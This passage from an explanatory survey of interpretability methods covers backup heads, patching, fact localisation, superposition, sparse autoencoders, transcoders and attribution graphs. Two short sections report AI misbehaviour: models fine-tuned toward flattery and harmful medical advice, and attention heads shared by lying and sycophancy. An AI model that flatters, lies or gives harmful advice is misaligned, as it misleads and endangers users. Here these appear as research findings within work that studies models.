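The rescaling result made Rushing and Nanda more cautious about their initial assumption that networks learn to repair themselves. Ablation puts a network into states that may never arise from any input, so some apparent repair could be accidental. They also suggest that backups are ordinary heads that act when a task hasn't yet been done. On this account, an early component signals that a name should be copied, the first head able to copy it does so, and later heads copy it only if that hasn't happened. When they fed the backup name movers the residual stream that the primary name movers normally read, the backups began copying names, which supports this explanation. It doesn't seem to cover every head, since previous-token and induction heads don't appear to have such replacements.

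Rescaling isn't the main cause, at least in the Mary and John circuit. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling factor fixed, the backups' effects still grew about 80% as much.

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair may do limited harm to circuit discovery. Researchers only need to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and the few most important components usually stand so far above the rest that they rank near the top even when their effects are greatly underestimated. The results of Vaidyanathan and colleagues partly support this. Name mover 9.9 had an effect of 2.575 when they restored it in the altered run (denoising), but only 0.294 when they disrupted it in the intact run (noising). It ranked first under denoising and twelfth under noising, which would still put it in a circuit of 26 heads. But the four backups that most resemble name movers dropped from ranks between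 4 and 12 to ranks between 15 and 128.

Denoising alone misses other heads. The previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads help to detect a repeated name, but the altered sentence has no repeated name for the rest of the network to use, so restoring one of these heads has almost no effect. Noising ranked all nine of them in the top 26, while denoising ranked only one that high. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

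Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that "backup" heads behave in several different ways. Three of the four heads that resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the primary name movers are working, so they act more like additional name movers. Head 10.2 is a true backup, with an effect that grows from 0.05 to 0.31 without the primaries. Head 11.2 normally hurts performance by 0.36 but helps by 0.24 after the primaries are patched. Patching one head at a time can't distinguish these cases.

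### Why researchers can't test every set

The obvious remedy is to patch heads in combination, but the number of combinations grows too fast:

| | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 144 | 1,024 |
| Pairs | 10,296 | 523,776 |
| Sets of three | 487,344 | 178,433,024 |

A model with n heads has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of heads, so seven times as many heads give about 50 times as many pairs. Testing pairs isn't enough, since Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by removing three heads together. They knew which three to remove because they had already worked out what those heads do. Testing every possible set of heads in GPT-2 small would take 2¹⁴⁴ experiments, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Even their finished circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test exhaustively for completeness.

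Gong and colleagues avoid most of the search by starting from a set of primary heads that the researcher already knows. They measure each remaining head's effect with the primary heads in place and again with them removed, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. The number of experiments therefore grows only linearly with the number of heads. With the three name movers as the primary heads, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model alone. The result depended on removing the right heads, since removing other sets of three that did similar damage gave only about 40%.

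In eight other models, the heads chosen by this method completed a circuit for repeated sequences better than random heads did. They did better than a simpler choice, the next-strongest induction heads, in only five of the eight. The method also can't help a researcher who hasn't yet found the primary heads, perhaps because self-repair has hidden them.

### Holding witnesses fixed

In *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues try to handle backups without first knowing which heads are primary. They borrow an idea from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so comparing the outcomes with and without her throw suggests that it made no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle,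 her throw does make a difference, because without it the bottle would have stayed intact.

In a network, the facts held fixed are the outputs of some components downstream of the patch, which they call *witnesses*. Let M be the set of heads to patch and W the set of witnesses. The effect is then

effect = output with M and W both intact − output with M patched and W held at its original values

With the primary as M and the backup as W, the earlier example gives 3 − 0 = 3. Since researchers rarely know which components are backups, Vaidyanathan and colleagues average this effect over many choices of M and W and call the result a *witness-integrated set effect*.

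In GPT-2 small, this reverses the ranking of the two groups of name-copying heads:

| | Without witnesses | With witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Primary name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Without witnesses, the backups look about five times as important as the primaries, because they can fill in for the primaries but the primaries apparently can't fully fill in for them. With witnesses, the primaries look more important, as Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit would predict.

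Sampling enough sets to score every head in this way is still too slow for a large model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore built *JuntaLearner*, a program that learns which sets are worth testing. It works as follows:

1. Give every head the same starting score.
2. Draw several sets of heads at random, favouring heads with higher scores. If the researcher has chosen to use witnesses, draw some from the components downstream of each set.
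3. Patch each set on pairs of prompts and measure the loss of the behaviour.
4. Use gradients to raise the scores of heads that make a large loss more likely, then draw again.
5. Reduce the size of the sets as training goes on. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sizes were 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7.
6. Rank the heads by the gradients recorded along the way, and take as many from the top as the circuit should contain.

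The large early sets can contain both a primary head and its backup, and the smaller sets help to tell individual heads apart. The number of patched runs depends on the training budget, whereas testing heads one at a time takes more runs for every head added.

The team tested JuntaLearner on five tasks, including the Mary and John task, two-digit addition and subject-verb agreement. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B with 448 heads, and Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024. The team measured how well the chosen heads performed the task alone, how much of the behaviour disappeared when those heads were patched, and how little the patching harmed other tasks. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 on the measure of how much behaviour disappeared, where 1 means that patching the chosen heads does as much damage as patching all heads. Exact patching of single heads scored 0.64, and the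 best of the faster gradient-based estimates scored 0.56. Choosing the best setting for each task raised JuntaLearner's score to 0.67, but required searching dozens of settings per task.

JuntaLearner is therefore only slightly more accurate than ordinary patching on average. Its bigger advantage is speed in large models. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes, while patching each head individually took 97 minutes. At the single-head rate, testing all pairs of heads would take about 34 days, and testing all sets of three would take about 32 years. In the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was 2 to 8 times slower than single-head patching.

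It is also unclear how much the witnesses help. Holding all eligible witnesses fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it reduced the harm to other tasks but lowered the other two scores. For all five tasks in that model, the settings that did the least harm to other tasks used witnesses. The default setting that Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose for each model uses no witnesses. By contrast, starting with large sets improved all three scores in every model compared with training on single heads. This fits the earlier example, where patching both heads reveals the same 3 logits as freezing the backup. The main experiments also left out the MLPs, so they don't show whether the method can find repair by neurons.

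### Where a model stores a fact

Facts raise a different problem, because researchers have disagreed about what would count as finding one. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a kind of denoising called *causal tracing*. In one example, the model is given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and assigns "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.1%. The researcher then restores the original outputs at one token position across several neighbouring layers, often five or ten, and measures how much of the probability returns. Restoring several layers at once makes the location less precise.

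On average, the tracing results pointed to early or middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues then built ROME, which replaces a fact by changing one weight matrix in one MLP layer. Its edits worked best at that same token, and edits to the middle layers carried over best to reworded prompts. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that these layers store the fact.

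Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing results predict editing success for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly, and used ROME to replace each one at several layers. If editing works by changing the place where a fact is stored, it should succeed best at layers with a strong tracing result. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between tracing result and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

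For many facts, tracing also pointed to layers well outside the range that editing methods usually change, yet edits inside that range still worked. On average, ROME achieved over 96% of the possible improvement in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. When edits succeed at almost every layer, success at one layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there. Edits plausibly work at so many layers because they can write a new answer into the residual stream strongly enough to outweigh the old one, without removing the old fact.

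Tracing may still be right about where information is present, and Hase and colleagues consider it a reasonable way to study that. They also designed an editing task that closely resembles tracing, in which the edit must restore the right answer despite noise added to the subject. Tracing did predict success to some extent on this task, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than following the tracing result.

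*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge? (2024)* questions both the tracing and the editing evidence for the original argument. Many individual traces didn't show the pattern that Meng and colleagues described. ROME edits also did much worse on tests of symmetry and synonymy than on the edited statement itself, which suggests that they change an association between particular words more than a piece of knowledge. Zhang and Nanda found that the random noise used in tracing makes MLP layers stand out more sharply than swapping words does. The averaged map of early and middle layers is therefore a weak guide to any single fact. These experiments also treat whole layers as units, so they don't show how a fact is divided among neurons.

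### Reasoning across many tokens

Each behaviour described so far produces a single word. When a model writes out its reasoning, each new token becomes part of the input for the next, and a decision early in the text can determine the answer hundreds of tokens later. Patching at the final answer may then find only the heads that copy a conclusion the model has already written.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, deal with this by splitting the reasoning into separate decisions. They gave models lists of facts and rules, with letters standing for the facts, along with examples of how to write out each inference. Across four models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters, most tokens were easy to predict. The models were least certain at tokens that select a premise, determine whether to stop adding premises, or select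 a rule.

For each decision, they built pairs of equal-length prompts that lead to different choices, and fixed the reasoning text in advance so that all positions lined up. They then patched heads at the token just before the choice. Patching about 3% of heads, roughly 30 in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, restored most of the original behaviour in the altered run and removed most of it in the intact run. Ablating these heads also sharply reduced scores on two established reasoning benchmarks, while ablating the same number of random heads did little. The models could still write in the required format, so the damage was to the choices themselves. Scores on general-knowledge questions also fell, though by less, so the heads have other uses too.

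The earlier steps were harder to locate. The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt are in earlier layers, and the work is spread more widely among them. Nguyen and colleagues also looked for heads that follow the overall strategy in the examples, such as exploring every nearby fact before going deeper. The effects of these heads were weaker and varied between models and prompt formats. As in Chinchilla, patching worked best close to the decision. The search covered only attention heads, and the reasoning text followed a strict template, unlike ordinary reasoning.

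### Behaviours that come from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gives researchers another way to locate a behaviour, because they can compare the model before and after. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) tested whether a fine-tuned behaviour arises while the model reads the prompt or while it writes its answer. As a model processes text, it saves the keys and values of earlier tokens in the *KV cache* and uses them to process later tokens. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 behaviours each. They then had the original model write an answer using the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model write one using the original's cache.

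Habits of style, such as always answering in German, mostly transferred to the original model when it used the fine-tuned model's cache, and so did dispositions such as flattery or giving harmful advice. For example, a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never did so by itself, but did 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer. New skills, such as extracting records into a structured format, mostly didn't transfer, and seem to depend on the changed weights while the model generates its answer.

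Much of the shift came from a few positions, including fixed tokens in the system prompt and the last token before the answer. These tokens were the same in every training example, so fine-tuning may have stored the behaviour there. A researcher who patches only the answer tokens would miss these positions. But cache patching replaces every layer's contribution at a position, so it narrows down the place in the text without identifying the heads. The fine-tuned models relied less on their own cache when the learning rate was higher or when fine-tuning changed all the weights.

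Sun, Zhang and colleagues (*Weight Patching*, 2026) look for the components whose weights carry the change made by fine-tuning. They point out that a head can matter in activation patching because it collects signals from earlier components, even if fine-tuning barely changed the head itself. They keep the prompt the same, copy the weights of one head or neuron from an instruction-tuned model into its base model, and measure how far the base model's internal state moves towards a direction associated with following instructions.

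The results suggest that components in shallow layers carry much of the learned change, heads in the middle layers then collect and route it, and later components turn it into output. A researcher using activation patching alone could mistake the collecting heads for the source. However, Sun and colleagues measured the first two stages by similarity to an internal direction, which is only indirect evidence about what the model writes. Testing every neuron exactly would also have taken too much computation, so they screened the neurons with a gradient-based estimate.

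### Several turns and tool calls

These studies of reasoning and fine-tuning cover single responses, whereas an AI agent may work through many turns and call outside tools. When an agent runs a search, for example, it writes a query and receives the results as new text. Patching one head early in the task might change the query and therefore the results, so later token positions in the patched and unpatched runs would no longer match. The researcher couldn't then copy activations from one run to the other position by position. Fixing the text in advance, as Nguyen and colleagues did, keeps the positions aligned, but it also removes any effect an early decision has through the tool's reply.

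## Describing a component that does several jobs

Patching can show that a head matters for a task without showing what the head does. A full description explains what makes the component activate and how its output affects later components, two parts that Sharkey and colleagues treat separately. Researchers can get either part wrong even when they have found the right component.

In the Mary and John circuit, for example, Wang and colleagues found that the induction heads pass on a signal about where the repeated name first appeared, but they couldn't say how the model represents that place. It might have used the name's position in the sentence or the distance between the two mentions of "John". Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* that the signal instead indicates whether the repeated name came before or after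 the word "and". To test this, they patched the outputs of the two attention layers that contain the induction heads, at the second "John". They first used prompts with different names, an extra phrase at the start and extra words between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against zeroing the same outputs. When they instead changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained. Researchers had known the right heads since 2022, but anyone who took "position" literally would have predicted the wrong result in both experiments.

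Most components do things besides the task under study. Researchers call a component *polysemantic* if it responds to, or does, several apparently unrelated things. The best-known explanation is superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

*Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. Suppose a network must store three features in only two numbers. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

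- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores an input by adding the directions of the active features. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. A *ReLU* then replaces negative results with zero.

| Active features | Stored vector | Values read for features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
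|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the model recovers it perfectly, because the ReLU removes its negative interference with the other two. When two are active, the model recovers both at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out completely.

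The network could instead give features 1 and 2 an axis each and drop feature 3. Which choice is better depends on how often the features are active together. Suppose that each feature has the value 1 with probability p, independently of the others, and is otherwise 0. Dropping feature 3 produces a squared error of 1 whenever that feature is active, so the average error is p. The overlapping arrangement produces an error of 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are:

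average error = 3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

If each feature is active 1% of the time, the overlapping arrangement has an average error of 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for dropping a feature. If each is active half the time, the errors are 0.56 and 0.5, so dropping a feature is slightly better. Overlap therefore causes little error when features are *sparse*, meaning rarely active. Many features of language are plausibly sparse, since most words in a text have nothing to do with any given person or subject. Larger spaces also have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

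### What the toy model showed

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that ordinary training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features, x, into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction, and b adds a constant to each feature's value. The training loss is the squared error for each feature, multiplied by the feature's importance, I. When exactly one feature is active, with the value 1, the possible losses add up to

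Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum gets smaller as the network represents more features. The second gets larger as their directions overlap, but only when the overlap is positive, because the ReLU removes negative values. A small negative constant b can remove slight positive overlaps too. Without the ReLU, negative overlap would also add to the loss, and the loss would be lowest if the network represented only as many features as it has dimensions.

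In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. In simpler cases with one or two dimensions, the best arrangement changed abruptly as the features became sparser.

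These networks were trained on artificial data, on a task designed to reward compression, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the results would apply to real networks. Later work has mostly extended the model rather than settled that question. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which gives all features equal importance, distinguishes full representation from partial representation, in which directions overlap but the network still leaves some features out. Overlapping directions therefore don't imply that a network has stored every feature in its data.

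Superposition also affects the connections between features. If two features have overlapping directions, a weight that reads one will also pick up some of the other, which looks like a connection even if it plays no useful part in the computation. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections "interference weights" in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and consider them a central problem in going from explaining a model's behaviour on one prompt to explaining it in general.

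### Polysemanticity without superposition

Polysemanticity is something researchers observe, whereas superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. There are at least three others:

- *The features don't line up with the neurons.* Two neurons have room for two features, but the features' directions may lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features.
- *The researcher doesn't recognise the feature.* A network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. A neuron that computes the sum x + y will respond when either number is large, and may look as though it has two unrelated triggers.
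- *The network doesn't represent the information as directions.* For example, it may memorise some data in a code that has no separate direction for each property.

The remedy for polysemanticity depends on its cause. If features don't line up with neurons but there are no more features than axes, rotating the axes will separate them. Under superposition, there are more features than axes, so no rotation can separate them. Researchers then need a method that allows for more features than axes, such as a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features. As of 2026, researchers still disagree about how much of the polysemanticity in language models is due to superposition.

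### Labels that depend on the dataset

The usual way to label a neuron is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the label can depend on which dataset the texts come from. They ranked sentences from four datasets by how strongly they activated each neuron in BERT, an early Google language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with dates, and those from a collection of novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

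Bolukbasi and colleagues examined only 25 units, which were entries in the model's final vector rather than neurons inside an MLP layer, but their comparison with random directions makes the warning more general. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single units, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each dataset occupies its own region, and nearby sentences within a region tend to be similar, so the furthest sentences in almost any direction will have something in common.

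More recent methods give each neuron several labels. In *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), language models write a broad description of the texts that activate a neuron, break it into simple conditions, and group similar conditions. They then revise each group's label by checking how well it predicts the neuron's activations. The method produced about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and between two and two and a half in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These counts depend on how it groups conditions, so they don't show that Llama's neurons are twice as polysemantic. Even with several revised labels per neuron, predicted and actual activations in Llama correlated at only 0.39 to 0.52. The method also starts from texts that activate a neuron strongly, so it may miss what the neuron does at lower activations.

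### Heads with unrelated jobs

Attention heads can also do several jobs. Sharkey and colleagues cite a head in a four-layer transformer without MLPs that attends to the previous token in some places and works as an induction head in others. In computer code, it also attends from one indented line to another with deeper indentation. The induction and indentation jobs both matter to the model's predictions. When researchers blocked the head's normal attention at the relevant token, the share of prompts on which the model ranked the right token first fell from 93% to 25% for induction and from 100% to 4% for indentation.

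Kissane and colleagues tried to find out how common such heads are by examining all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They trained an SAE on the combined output of the heads in each layer. Each learned feature has a direction made up of one slice per head, so they could estimate how much a head contributes to a feature:

head's share = length of that head's slice ÷ sum of the lengths of all slices

For each head, they took the ten features with the largest shares and read the texts that activated them. All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. They then checked one head, 10.2, without using the SAE. Some of its features concern copying a digit from earlier in the text, and others completing web addresses. Ablating 10.2 raised the model's prediction error on both tasks more than ablating any other head in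 its layer. The same head is labeled a backup name mover in the Mary and John circuit, which doesn't describe its role in completing web addresses.

The 90% figure is a rough estimate, because the features came from an imperfect SAE and deciding which ones are related took judgement. If a head's ten features respond to ten different subjects, for example, it could have ten jobs or a single general job of tracking the subject. A head with ten related features could also have other jobs that appear further down the list.

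An attention head can be polysemantic without superposition. A neuron writes to the residual stream along a single direction, so if it has two meanings, later components need information from other neurons to tell which one applies. A head can write along many directions (up to 64 in GPT-2 small) and use different ones for different jobs. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out this difference and conclude that a method for separating a head's jobs must work both with and without superposition. They also suspect that some jobs are spread over several heads, none of which is easy to interpret alone, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

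### When a label from one task meets ordinary text

*HeadVis* is a tool for viewing what an attention head does across many kinds of text. Luger and colleagues used it on Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, and compared what some heads did with the labels narrower studies had given them.

One attention head helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On general text it does two other things. It attends from the second token of a year to the first, as in 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". It also attends between the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". These three behaviours account for most of the examples Luger and colleagues saw, and the head's internal activations form a separate cluster for each. But "years" is too broad a label for the second behaviour. When they tried different years in the same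 prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit they hadn't noticed from the examples.

Another head's label was too narrow. Earlier work had found that it selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It also acts when the model classifies the sentiment of a text or continues a dialogue. In each case, it seems to attend to content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one general job, but they don't have a description precise enough to test on every example. The correct-letter heads in Chinchilla may also have a more general job, since Lieberum and colleagues examined them only on multiple-choice questions.

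A third head followed a clear rule on test prompts, but the rule explained much less of its behaviour on ordinary text. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences stating that five cities are all in a certain country, although one is not. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other. On ordinary text, some of the head's strongest examples don't involve places at all, and others mention only places in the same region. The rule seems to be a real part of what the head does, but Luger and colleagues can't say how large a part. A researcher who saw only the 185 sentences would have little reason to doubt the label.

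### Removing one circuit harms other tasks

If components have several jobs, removing a circuit for one task should also damage others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks including the Mary and John task, addition and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of heads and MLP blocks that scored highest on a fast gradient-based estimate of patching. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the examples.

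These circuits did well by the usual standards. A median of 88.6% of the components selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit, and for most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating random components of the same types. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, because the circuits overlap heavily. On average, 56% of the components in either of two tasks' circuits were in both.

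Li and Subramani looked more closely at Llama-3.2-3B and found that most of its shared components are whole MLP blocks. A block contains thousands of neurons, and different tasks may depend on different ones, so part of the overlap comes from treating the block as a single unit. When they built circuits from individual neurons instead of heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit damaged that task far more than removing another task's circuit. But the neuron circuits didn't describe a task well in general, since a median of only 3.9% of the neurons selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit.

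The results also depend on the scoring method. With a second gradient-based method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 5.4 points more than removing another task's. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, less than half the overlap between different tasks under the first method. Some components may therefore appear shared because of how the method assigns scores, although removing them does damage performance.

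### How reuse can help

If every task had a separate circuit, researchers would have to start again for each one, and a full set of explanations might be no easier to understand than the model itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) make this point in favour of reuse in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They compared the Mary and John task with one in which a prompt lists coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then asks for the colour of the pencil. Using path patching in GPT-2 medium, they found that of the 32 heads in at least one of the two circuits, 25 (78%) are in both. Two random sets of the same sizes would share only about two of the model's 384 heads.

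Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to decide what to copy. In the coloured-objects task, three other heads replace the S-inhibition heads and pass on which object the question is about. Mostly the same mover heads as in the other task then copy that object's colour. The S-inhibition heads are also active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and don't help. This suggested an explanation for the model's poor accuracy of 49.6%. When Merullo and colleagues forced three S-inhibition heads and a negative name mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as the earlier account of the circuit predicted.

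The researchers had to know which colours were wrong, so this isn't a practical way to improve the model. It does show that an explanation developed for one task can predict the effect of an intervention in another. But the two tasks are similar, because both require the model to choose one of a few words in the prompt and copy it. Merullo and colleagues note that GPT-2 small's circuit for a different task, completing a range of years with a larger number, shares essentially no heads with its Mary and John circuit.

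Claims of reuse also need a comparison with chance. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports a set of heads that models use both for lying and for *sycophancy*, or agreeing with a user who is wrong. To qualify, a head must rank near the top on both tasks, which use prompts about different subjects. In a model with 1,024 heads, the cut-off is the top 32 for each task, and two random sets of 32 would share one head on average. A head's outputs on the two tasks must also point in similar directions, which helps to rule out heads that do two unrelated jobs. In the largest models, the shared heads were sufficient to produce the behaviour but not uniquely necessary, so understanding them would not explain every way these models can produce it.

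## Replacing components with learned features

The most developed response to polysemantic components is to train a second network that represents the same activity using features that are each active on only a few inputs. Kissane and colleagues used one to study the heads of GPT-2 small. Newer versions replace the model's MLP layers, so researchers can follow a computation from one feature to the next.

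### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reads an activation vector x, converts it into a long list of feature values f, and uses the list to rebuild the vector:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the constants b. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature in the model's activations. An SAE usually has many more features than x has entries, to allow for superposition. In its simplest form, with every column of W_dec kept at length 1, the training loss is

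loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

As a side effect, the penalty makes feature values too small. If only one feature is active and its true value is v, the loss is (v − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = v − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a true value of 3 comes out as 2.8. Many later designs change the penalty or the ReLU to reduce this shrinkage.

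An SAE lists the features present at one place in the model, but it doesn't show how the model computed them. In 2024, Dunefsky and Chlenski pointed out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that MLP layers are the main obstacle to tracing that computation. A typical SAE feature combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. The effect of a feature before the layer on a feature after it therefore depends on all the other inputs to those neurons.

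### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but a different target. It reads the input h of an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output y:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = |y − ŷ|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

Researchers can then replace the MLP layer with the transcoder. This makes connections between features easy to calculate. If an earlier feature writes along the direction (1, 2) and a later one reads along (0.5, 0.25), the weight between them is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1 for any prompt. When the earlier feature has the value 3, it adds 3 to the later feature's input.

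The right λ varies from model to model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to image generators, used the same λ for two of them. In one, between 137 and 584 features were active per image token, depending on the layer. In the other, the range was 867 to 2,986, because that model's feature values were about ten times smaller and the penalty hardly affected them.

### Merging features that repeat across layers

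Transcoders deal with polysemantic neurons, but not with behaviours that are spread over many layers. If a model strengthens the same piece of information in seven successive layers, a separate transcoder for each layer will learn seven versions of one feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from Anthropic, use a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) to merge them. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

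aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = W_dec¹→ˡ a¹ + W_dec²→ˡ a² + … + W_decˡ→ˡ aˡ

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ holds the values of the features that read from it, and ŷˡ is the rebuilt MLP output. A JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The loss adds up the errors at all layers, with a penalty for active features:

loss = Σₗ |yˡ − ŷˡ|² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c |W_dec,ᵢˡ| aᵢˡ)

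The tanh levels off, so a feature that is already strongly active pays little for growing stronger.

| Network | Reads | Rebuilds | Can replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | activations at one place | the same activations | no computation |
| Transcoder | the input of one MLP layer | that layer's output | one MLP layer |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the residual stream at every layer | the outputs of all MLP layers | all MLP layers together |

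Ameisen and colleagues compared the two kinds of transcoder on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With separate transcoders, the explanation contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced the chain to features in layer 1. Shorter chains are easier to read, and a missing feature in the middle is less likely to break them.

But merging can also hide part of the mechanism. In the same example, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then strengthened each other layer by layer. The CLT's simpler explanation leaves out this exchange, so it is wrong if the model works that way. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that in two open CLTs, the more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less its weights resembled those of any neuron in the model, with correlations between −0.59 and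 −0.93. They regard this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't follow the original computation.

### Building an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* is a diagram, for one prompt, of which features influenced which others and the output. Ameisen and colleagues build one as follows:

1. Train a CLT on the model. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
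2. Replace the outputs of all the MLP layers with the CLT's versions. This gives a *replacement model*.
3. Run the original model on the chosen prompt. At every layer and token position, record the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's version, and add it back in as an *error node*.
4. Freeze every head's attention pattern, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values from that run.
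5. Calculate the edges between nodes.
6. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
7. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
8. Test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

Step 2 alone gives only a rough copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement model for an 18-layer research model, using only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's top choice matched the original's on 50% of them. After steps 3 and 4, the copy's output matches the original's exactly, but the error nodes guarantee this, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, the match also holds only for the prompt that supplied the errors.

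Freezing the attention patterns makes step 5 simple. The only nonlinear operations left are the features' own thresholds, so each feature's input is an exact sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

edge from s to t = value of s × weight from s to t

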